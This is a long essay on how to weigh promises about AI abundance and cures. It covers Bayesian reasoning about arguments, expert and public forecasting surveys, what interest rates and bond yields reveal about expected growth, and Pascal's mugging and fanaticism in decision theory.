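Some claims can be true only if something else we believe is false. A perpetual-motion machine could work only if the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in physics, were false, so an inventor's claim to have one can't be more probable than the failure of that law. Similarly, if a doctor is 95% sure that trials of drugs to prevent Alzheimer's disease will still take at least five years in the early 2030s, she can give at most a 5% chance to any promise that depends on much shorter trials.

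How much this lowers a claim's probability depends on how strong the evidence is for the belief the claim contradicts. Decades of records support the belief that trials of slow diseases take years. The belief that only people can do advanced intellectual work rested mainly on the absence of machines that could, and AI has already weakened it. The 5% prior suggested earlier already reflects the slowness of past technologies, so lowering it again for that reason alone would count the same facts twice.

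The conflict is harder to see when a speaker presents an argument instead of a bare claim. For example:

1. AI will be able to do most work by 2031.
2. If so, it will make necessities very cheap by 2036.
3. If necessities are very cheap, everyone will be able to get them.
4. Someone who can get all the necessities doesn't need savings.
5. You will therefore need no savings after 2036.

Suppose a listener finds each of the first four statements 90% likely. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 40%, so if the conclusion follows from them, she should consider it at least 60% likely. If she considers it only 10% likely, her beliefs are inconsistent. She can accept the conclusion, or she can decide that she was too confident about the four statements, because the chance that all of them are true can't exceed 10% if the conclusion is only 10% likely.

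It is often sound to reject a premise because the conclusion is less believable than the premise, though it can look like cheating. The philosopher G. E. Moore did this with arguments that we can't know whether the external world exists. He was more certain that he had two hands than of any philosophical premise that implied he couldn't know it. The listener has a better case for doing this if her 10% is based on independent evidence, such as how earlier promises of abundance turned out. If she gives the conclusion 10% only because she dislikes it, the argument is a good reason to raise that number.

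She may also be unable to tell which premise is wrong, a situation Scott Alexander discusses in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once someone had proved it to them. Alexander at first agreed, then decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people. In the 2019 version, *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he writes that he could probably out-argue an average uneducated person, who would be unwise to believe everything he said.

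Alexander had been in the same position when he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then his critics did, and then the replies to those critics did. Alexander concluded that almost any skilled writer could convince him in this field, so his feeling of conviction was worthless as evidence. The sensible response was to ignore the arguments and keep the ordinary view.

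By Bayes' rule, a convincing argument is weak evidence for a listener who can't spot its errors. If a skilful speaker convinces such a listener 90% of the time when right and 80% of the time when wrong, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and three independent ones would raise a prior of 5% to only about 7%. For a listener who can spot errors, and is therefore convinced by just 10% of false arguments, the ratio is 9. One convincing argument would then raise the same prior to about 32%, and a second independent one would raise it to about 81%.

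People may use this excuse in fields where they could have learned to judge. Alexander limits his own helplessness to carefully constructed arguments in subjects he knows little about. A person who applied it to everything said about AI would have missed the progress that surprised the forecasters of 2022. It also works poorly when there is no ordinary view to fall back on. A reader can rely on people who run trials for slow diseases to judge whether those trials will remain slow, but specialists disagree about what machines will be able to do in 2036.

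### When better evidence replaces the request

A request is only indirect evidence about a claim, so direct evidence can outweigh it. Chaucer's alchemist hid silver in a hollow piece of charcoal. Suppose he had instead made silver from materials the priest bought himself, with a goldsmith watching, and that a fraud could manage this only once in 100,000 attempts. That would raise the probability that his claim was true from less than 0.1% to about 99%. Without the suspicious request it would have reached 99.9%, so the request would hardly matter.

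The request can stop mattering once people have tested the claim directly. If a company refuses to let outsiders run a trial of its drug, people may reasonably suspect that it expects a bad result. But once outsiders have run a large and careful trial anyway, the refusal adds nothing to what they found. One LessWrong commenter made this point against Szabo's admirers, writing that the social dynamics around an issue may hint at what is worth thinking about but stop mattering once a person has worked through the facts.

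This is correct for people who can evaluate the evidence themselves. Most investors and voters can't evaluate a proof or a clinical dataset, so they will keep relying on indirect signs, and the absence of secrecy or haste is a fairly good one.

### Unwelcome claims

People can easily mistake their dislike of a claim's implications for evidence against it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis told the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic to wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. His explanation implied that they had been infecting and killing their own patients. Many doctors rejected his theory, although the clinic's death rate had fallen from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. The theory was painful to accept, but that wasn't evidence against it, because frauds don't usually ask people to blame themselves for deaths.

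Some claims about AI are also painful for some people to believe. A translator or programmer who accepts the boldest forecasts must accept that skills built over decades may soon be worth little. That is a motive to find the forecasts absurd, and someone who owns shares in an AI company has a motive to find them obvious. High stakes don't make a claim improbable either. As another LessWrong commenter argued, we can dismiss perpetual motion because a known law of physics rules it out, but enormous consequences alone don't show that people can't cause or prevent them.

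### Warnings of doom

The demand argument applies to anyone who makes a demand, including people who warn that AI will destroy humanity. Cohen told his story about the alien to criticise these people. He says they treat catastrophe as inevitable and any work on AI as hastening it, and that some of them ask for money to study safety without building anything. He finds it just as plausible that AI could bring a utopia, or that safety research could postpone disaster by centuries. The AI Now Institute observes that warnings of extinction often have the same effect as utopian promises, because both make AI seem all-powerful.

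A sceptic who applies the argument to only one side will get a distorted result. Suppose she gives utopia and catastrophe a 10% chance each, and both claims come with requests that warrant a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If she applies the ratio only to utopia, its probability falls to 3.6% and she will think catastrophe almost three times as likely. Applying it to both would have left them equal at 3.6%.

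The ratio should still depend on the request, and on whether the speaker gains or loses by making it. Someone who wants a small group to have emergency powers over AI is asking for an end to ordinary checks, which deserves suspicion whether the emergency is the loss of a utopia or an approaching disaster. Direct evidence also matters. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, and readers can examine the assumptions behind promised cures in the same way.

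### Needing more evidence to act

Many objections that sound like the demand argument are about how sure someone has to be before acting. The philosopher Keith DeRose imagined a man who wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday, sees a long queue, and considers returning on Saturday. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open. But suppose a large payment will fail unless he deposits the cheque before Monday. Then it seems natural to say that he doesn't know and should check, even though his evidence is the same.

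Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, conclude that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, because it lets practical concerns affect a question that seemed to be about evidence alone. Its critics find it odd that a person could lose knowledge merely because a mistake would now have worse consequences. They say the person knows as much as before but needs to be surer when more is at stake. On both accounts, higher stakes can raise the standard for acting while the probability that the bank will be open stays the same.

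The earlier retirement example works like this, since spending one's savings made sense only if abundance was more than 83% likely. Suppose learning to use AI tools would gain 10 units of well-being if abundance comes and lose 1 if it doesn't. Learning them makes sense if abundance is more than about 9% likely. Someone who gives abundance a 20% chance should therefore learn the tools and keep the savings. She has used the same 20% in both decisions, so an optimist would be wrong to accuse her of not taking the promise seriously.

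The distinction also protects her from requests that come one at a time. In the investment frauds that the Macquarie article describes, victims watch a fake balance grow, then face one fee after another when they try to withdraw the money. Each fee looks small beside the balance. If she compares each new request with the promised reward, she may agree to all of them, so she should add up everything the speaker is likely to want and decide whether her evidence would justify the total.

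High stakes don't always favour refusing what a claim asks for. Demanding certainty can do as much harm as credulity, since patients may die while a regulator waits for overwhelming evidence about a drug that works. When wrongly granting a request and wrongly refusing it would both do serious harm, how probable the claim must be to justify granting it depends on the size of each harm.

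## What expert panels, markets, public bodies and the public conclude

Anyone deciding whether to act on a promise about AI needs a starting estimate of the probability that it will come true, and few people can work one out from growth models and trial registries. They can use the judgement of people who study the question, who bet money on it or who plan budgets around it. But these people have usually answered a somewhat different question, and many of them have read the same evidence.

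### Two panels of forecasters

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete. Participants forecast average yearly US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first taking everything into account and then assuming that AI's abilities would progress slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030.

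In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts for 2045–2049. The last column gives the range from the median of the participants' low (10th percentile) estimates to the median of their high (90th percentile) estimates.

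| Group | Yearly growth, everything considered | If AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the economists' 3.5% annual growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their ordinary forecast. But Amodei has suggested 10–20% a year, and even 10% is above every range in the table. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023, so many people might see little of the gain.

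The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to explain such modest growth. Not all of these reasons fit the rapid scenario. A shortage of power stations could hold back even very capable machines, but an ageing population matters much less if robots can staff the factories. Some economists may have found the scenario so implausible that they didn't fully think through its consequences.

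Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement over long-run growth was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon such AI would arrive, so an impressive new model does little to resolve it.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, and people willing to spend eight hours on it may take AI more seriously than their colleagues do. The scenarios are also limited, because experts who expected less progress than the slow one describes had to choose it anyway. In that scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes.

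A second panel seems to expect much more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that used the "Technological Richter Scale", Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts thought that by 2040 AI had a 35% chance of being at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10.

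These experts see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. That doesn't contradict the economists' forecasts, because agriculture transformed society without making the economy grow quickly. The scale also measures how large AI's effect would be, not whether it would be good, so the one-in-three figure doesn't show that experts expect abundance.

Experts expected an average level of 8.06 in this survey, up from 7.86 when the same question was asked nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. If a panel keeps revising in the same direction, it is reacting too slowly, and a better estimate lies a little beyond its latest figure. Two surveys are too few to establish such a pattern, but the panel's short-term forecasts also suggest that it reacts too slowly. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to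 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. METR credited a model with 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Why the definition of AGI moves the date

The same panel gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does arrive, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to account for the possibility that it doesn't arrive gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and the probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

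These dates are late partly because the definition is strict. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. If AI passed this test in 99 out of 100 occupations by 2032 but failed in the last one until 2050, the date for AGI would be 2050, although most of the economic effect could have come many years earlier. A footnote to the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the best human performance but only on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks.

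Forecasters expect AI to pass an easier test much sooner. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that since late 2023 users of the forecasting website Metaculus have put the probability of AI reaching human-level intelligence before 2040 above 95%. The test in that question is an exam in which a machine competes with graduate students. The easier test probably explains much of the gap between 95% and the expert panel's 20%, but not all of it, because Metaculus attracts different people. Scott Alexander used a third definition, AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, when he gave even odds of AGI by 2034.

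The panel had to forecast whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so each forecaster was predicting colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. This is a practical way to settle a question that has no official judge, but it can confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report after readers noticed an error involving a similarly framed question.

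### The interest-rate test

Forecasters on a panel lose little if they are wrong, whereas investors lose money. The prices of government bonds may therefore show what investors believe about growth. The argument runs as follows:

1. People prefer steady consumption to poverty now and riches later.
2. If they expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
3. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise.

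Economists summarise this in a formula:

real interest rate = time preference + (aversion to unequal consumption over time × growth in consumption per person)

Time preference is how much people favour having something now over a year later. The aversion term measures how strongly they want to even out good and bad years. Suppose time preference is 1% a year and aversion is 1. The real interest rate should then be 3% if people expect growth of 2%, and 11% if they are certain of 10% growth.

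Because investors can't be certain whether growth will be fast, they should weight a bond's value in each case by its probability. A bond that pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, is worth $74.41 today at the 3% rate expected without fast growth and $35.22 at the 11% rate expected with it. If investors see a 20% chance of fast growth, they will pay 0.8 × $74.41 + 0.2 × $35.22, or about $67, which implies a yearly return of 4.2%.

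| Chance of 10% growth for ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

Actual rates are far below the bottom rows. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) puts the average yield on long-term US government bonds in 2023–4 at around 4.25%. Subtracting inflation of a little over 2% leaves a real rate of about 2%, so investors as a group clearly did not expect explosive growth. But a 5% chance of explosive growth would add only 0.3 percentage points to the real rate, and nobody knows people's time preference well enough to distinguish that from no chance at all.

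Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed the test in January 2023. They added that fear of extinction should also raise rates, since people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. A rise in rates could therefore point to either sudden abundance or sudden catastrophe, while low rates are evidence against both. They thought low rates could mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

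The second explanation is possible because believers may control too little money to move the price. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rose from 2% to 6%, the bond would lose about two-thirds of its value. A trader who had bet against it would make a large profit, but only if other investors changed their minds before she ran out of money. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2035 may not be able to hold the bet until then.

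Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. People have little reason to save for more of what they already buy, but they may save more to afford treatments or experiences that don't exist yet. The same problem makes interest rates a poor test of promises about health. Someone who expects to live to 150 has a long retirement to pay for, so a credible promise of longer life could push rates down.

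### How bonds reacted to new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in rates instead of their level. They tracked US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the simple theory is right and the models raised expectations of growth, yields should have risen. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

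The researchers then divided the releases according to whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, but not around the 13 that pushed it back. On the simplest reading, each release reduced the yearly growth in consumption that investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points. Thirty such reductions would add up to 1.5 points, which is most of normal American growth. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

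- AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares. The people who buy bonds may then expect to be poorer even though the country is richer.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of any extra money, and more saving lowers interest rates.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion.

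Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the third explanation, because the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases. They can't decide between the others.

Theory can't settle whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates either. In Maresca's (2025) model, expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. In a later model by the same economist, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

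The results also depend on which releases are included. Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models, adding many open ones, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or the dates may have coincided with other news. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, whose sample runs later, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. In Andrews and Farboodi's own data, leaving out two or three well-chosen dates makes the main result statistically insignificant.

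A reader should therefore change her mind very little. Suppose she thinks yields were 50% likely to fall like this if explosive growth is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, which lowers a prior of 5% to 4.2%.

### Why share prices give a different answer

Judging by the stock market alone, investors seem convinced by the claims about AI. In a commentary in The Japan Times, Andrews and Farboodi note that Nvidia's market value had passed $4 trillion and that AI companies' valuations suggest investors expect enormous profits.

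One company can make enormous profits while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. If investors want $5 of yearly profit for every $100 they put in, a company worth $4 trillion has to earn $200 billion a year, which is less than 1% of American GDP. It could earn that by taking business from rivals or by helping customers cut their wage bills, and neither requires the economy to grow by 10% a year. A share price also combines what investors expect a company to earn with how much they value future money, whereas the price of a safe bond depends mainly on the second. Bond prices are therefore more relevant than share prices to a promise about everyone's living standards, despite the difficulties of interpreting them.

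### What official forecasts assume

Public bodies have to publish growth forecasts even if they have no firm view of AI. Karger and colleagues collected nine forecasts of American growth in 2025–2029 from public and private bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The two forecasts available for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%, well below the 2.5% that the economists in the survey expected.

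These are forecasts of total growth, so we can't tell from them how much growth the forecasters expect from AI. A forecaster could expect a large boost from AI and an equally large loss from an ageing population. Estimates of AI's own effect are more useful, but they measure different things. The figures below also come from Karger and colleagues.

| Source | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
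| CBO | Total factor productivity grows by 0.8% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.1% in the late 2040s | All causes, including AI |
| OECD | AI adds 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity for ten years | AI alone, in countries where it affects many jobs |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group | AI makes GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | AI alone |

Under the OECD's range, AI would raise output per hour by 4% to 14% over a decade. The low end assumes that firms adopt AI slowly, and the high end that they quickly adopt more capable systems. In the Penn Wharton estimate, as in Acemoglu's, AI brings a nearly one-off gain, so it adds almost nothing to yearly growth in the long run.

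Official forecasters also have good reason to be cautious. Kung, Lustig and Paron cite a CBO rule of thumb that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected, the federal government loses $572 billion of revenue over ten years. If a budget office counted on an AI boom that didn't come, the government would face a large shortfall. The office's central forecast would probably be much the same whether its staff gave explosive growth a 1% or a 10% chance, so a central forecast that doesn't include a boom is only weak evidence against one.

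### The public and the experts

The public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The gap between experts and the public was larger for problem-solving, which 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public thought AI would improve.

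Ordinary polls find a wider gap between experts and the public than long forecasting surveys do. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. People who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys are probably more interested in AI than a random sample of adults.

In the economists' survey, members of the public gave the rapid scenario an 18% chance, slightly more than the economists did, so their doubts aren't simply about the technology. They were also more willing to support a job guarantee, which only 14% of the economists favoured. Many may expect powerful AI but doubt that its benefits will reach them. Their experience of past technologies is some evidence about whether they will benefit, but it won't help them judge how long a drug trial will take.

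Experts may be too optimistic because people who expect little good from AI seldom make a career of it. Both experts and the public may also rely on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a technology's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the opposite.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments published in 2000. In the first, students rated the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, and some had to answer quickly. Those students' ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed, as we would expect if they were falling back on a general feeling. In the second, students read a short text about the benefits or risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower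 their estimate of the risks, although what they read didn't mention risks.

Feelings can't fully explain the experts' views on AI. In the institute's survey, 68.4% of them thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same share as among the public. Amodei also rates both the benefits and the dangers of AI as very high, which simply liking the technology wouldn't explain. A reader can test herself by writing down separate estimates of a benefit and a risk, with the evidence for each. If an article about cancer drugs makes her less worried about cyberattacks, her feelings probably caused the change.

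### Combining sources that share evidence

Suppose a reader gives a promise a 5% chance, then learns that three well-informed groups each give it 14%. If all three started from 5% as well, each group's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. What she should conclude depends on where that evidence came from:

- If all three groups relied on the same charts and papers, she has one piece of evidence, and the answer is 14%.
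- If each group had completely separate evidence, she can multiply the three ratios to get about 30, and the answer is 61%.
- If most of the evidence was common to all three, with a ratio of 2.5, and each group also had a little of its own, with a ratio of 1.24, the combined ratio is about 4.8 and the answer is 20%.

The third case is the most realistic for AI. Experts, superforecasters and Metaculus users all follow METR's results and the same benchmarks, and the economists and the budget offices study the same record of American growth. To estimate how much a group adds, a reader can ask what its members know that the others don't, such as how unreleased models perform, which staff at AI companies have seen, or whether the last model saved money, which company managers know. She should also leave out anything she already counted in her prior, such as AI's recent progress.

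The claim that US GDP will double between 2030 and 2037 again starts with a prior of 5%. Economists have little experience of machines that can do most work, so they might well have missed such a boom. Suppose their forecasts were 50% likely to be this low if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false. The probability then falls to 2.8%. The official forecasts add almost nothing, because they rest on the same history. If interest rates were 70% likely to be this low with a boom coming and 95% likely without one, the probability falls to about 2.1%. The promise to cure most major diseases stays at 5%, because growth forecasts and bond yields aren't much evidence of whether a drug will work.

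## Very large payoffs with small or uncertain probabilities

A low probability doesn't settle whether to act on a promise, because the decision also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a foundation is considering two projects that would each need $1 million. One has a 50% chance of producing $4 million of benefit, so its expected benefit is $2 million. The other has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing $1 trillion, so its expected benefit is $100 million. The foundation's director finds this absurd and cuts the probability to one in a billion, which lowers the expected benefit to $1,000. The man proposing the project then says he was too modest and success would be worth $10,000 trillion. If she leaves the probability at one in a billion, his project's expected benefit rises to $10 million, again more than the first project's, although he has given her no new evidence.

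### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. The arrows denote repeated operations that produce enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and a fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger still.

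Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a standard way of setting priors that gives a lower probability to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. The stranger's number takes only a few symbols to write, so he can raise the stakes enormously while barely lengthening the description. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth has millions of zeros after the decimal point, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives an unimaginable number of expected deaths. An AI that followed the formula strictly would therefore pay him, though most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

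Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a promise, which makes the story closer to the promises about AI. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks the chance of seeing that money is perhaps 1 in 1,000, and the chance of seeing 2,000 times the contents is much lower. The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

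Pascal's mistake seems to be that he named a probability before he heard the size of the promise.

### Lower odds for larger promises

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He gives the mugger a formula instead of a single number. The chance of receiving x days of bliss is

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

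A promise of one day has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept, and larger promises have smaller chances. Multiplying the formula by x shows that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that for any offer of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising the same amount. The expected benefit again grows without limit. Pascal can answer with a formula that falls faster, but his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan therefore reject this solution as ad hoc.

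Real promises do give us a reason to assign lower odds to larger benefits. Curing every major disease requires curing Alzheimer's and several others, so it must be less likely than curing Alzheimer's alone. But that doesn't tell us how fast the probability should fall as the promised benefit grows, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows that the rate matters. If the probability falls more slowly than the benefit grows, a large enough promise always justifies paying. If it falls faster, the mugger can split his request. A listener who refuses to pay $20 for one vast reward may agree to pay a penny 2,000 times for 2,000 smaller ones, because each smaller promise is easier to believe. She can avoid this by judging the requests together.

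Hiller and Hasan prefer another answer, which they call "many muggers". Pascal has no more reason to think that the mugger will reward him for paying than that some other magical being will reward him for refusing. He hadn't considered the second possibility because nobody had mentioned it, and once he does, the two cancel out. Yudkowsky had already doubted that such possibilities would cancel exactly, and even the slightest imbalance, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine whether Pascal should pay. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think either possibility outweighs the other.

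This answer is convincing for magic but doesn't apply to medical research. Paying for a trial of a cancer drug makes a cure at least slightly more likely than refusing to pay, so no opposing possibility cancels the benefit. Hiller and Hasan accept small chances of this kind. Their Pascal agrees that the slight harm from driving his car counts against the trip.

### Penalising claims of unusual influence

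Robin Hanson suggested lowering the odds for a reason unrelated to wanting to keep the wallet. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* dates his suggestion, a comment on Yudkowsky's post, to 21 October 2007. As LessWrong explains it, only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 can be in a position to decide the fate of that many others, so a listener should divide the probability by roughly the number of people she would supposedly affect. If the mugger multiplies that number by a billion, the probability falls by the same factor and the expected payoff doesn't grow. MacAskill uses similar reasoning to assign a very low prior to the claim that we are among the most influential people in history.

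*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this "leverage penalty" would make us far too pessimistic about climate change. Trillions of people may live in the centuries to come, so the chance that humanity can do anything about global warming would start at around one in trillions. The objection overstates the problem, because about 8 billion living people share the influence. If 8 trillion people are still to come, each of us affects about a thousand of them, and evidence can overcome a penalty of one in a thousand.

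The same division matters for AI. If a million researchers, engineers and doctors together produce cures for 8 billion people, each of them helps 8,000 people on average. The penalty is therefore fairly mild for the claim that a whole industry will cure diseases, but severe for the claim that the speaker's company or your donation will decide humanity's future.

Yudkowsky raised a harder objection in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) people for five dollars, and the listener reduces the claim's prior probability by a penalty of that size. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. The listener should apparently still think he is a fraud, because no experience could be strong enough evidence. Nine independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each would overcome a prior of one in a billion. Overcoming the prior on the stranger's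 claim would take 10^100 such findings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Limiting the value or ignoring the chance

Another response is to limit how much any outcome can be worth, without changing the probability. If Pascal values no future at more than a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a million divided by 10 quadrillion, or one ten-billionth of a day.

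Such a limit is reasonable for pleasures that people tire of, but harder to defend for lives saved. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines an immortal being that eventually reaches its limit and then has no reason to do anything, even eat. Similarly, someone trying to reduce all human suffering would stop caring after helping enough people, no matter how many others still suffered. The value could instead approach the limit gradually, but then saving the last billion people might count for less than slightly improving the lives of the first thousand.

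A simpler rule is to ignore any chance below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit anyone who adopts such a rule. Someone who treats chances of one in 20 or less as zero will agree to roll a twenty-sided die, winning a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and losing everything she owns on a 20. If she keeps playing, she will probably be ruined within 14 rolls. The same bet works against someone with a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

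It is also unclear what the threshold should apply to. A company might have 10,000 candidate molecules, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of curing a disease. Someone who dismisses each chance as too small will test none of them, although there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one would work. She could avoid this mistake by applying the threshold to the whole programme. But a donor who pays to test a single molecule could describe it as part of the programme or as a separate gamble, and whether the threshold rules it out would depend on which description she chose.

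### Following expected value all the way

Some philosophers conclude that a large enough payoff can make up for any loss of probability, however small the remaining chance. Critics call this view fanaticism, and Hayden Wilkinson accepted the name in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022).

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate a decision. In a version of their argument, you are about to die, but you are certain to get one extra year of good life. Someone offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, which sounds like a good trade. Each later offer also multiplies the years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999. If you accept 10,000 such trades, you will almost certainly die today, in exchange for about a 1-in-22,000 chance of living for 10^10,000 years.

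There are three ways to respond, and each has a cost:

- Accept every trade. You then give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one, as Pascal did.
- Refuse at some point. At that trade, you turn down ten times as much life to avoid a very slight fall in your chance of getting it. People who limit value or ignore small chances have to do this somewhere.
- Say that each trade is an improvement but that the last position is still worse than the first. You then give up the principle that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

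Wilkinson raises a further problem for people who refuse such gambles. Suppose they put a limit on the total value of everything that ever happens. If people in some ancient civilisation were numerous and very happy, the total is already close to the limit, and a cure for cancer adds less. Whether to gamble on the cure would then depend partly on what archaeologists learn about those people, even though nothing we do now can affect them.

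Always maximizing expected value can lead to infinite or undefined values, as well as to Pascal losing his wallet. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n roubles, where n is the number of heads before that. Each possible number of heads adds the same amount to the expected prize, so the total is infinite. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal paid a million roubles to play and won four. LessWrong describes a related proof by Peter de Blanc that if an agent gives every computable hypothesis some probability and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, the expected value of its options is undefined. Such an agent can't use expected value to decide whether to pay the mugger, or to make any other choice.

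*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post for the effective altruism movement, argues that, given these results, the most promising reply is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying. The post concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking. This seems to be the position with the fewest drawbacks, as long as evidence could still change the listener's mind. It treats the mugging mainly as a question about what to believe, and she can still fund an unlikely cure when she has evidence for it.

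### Shrinking a rough estimate

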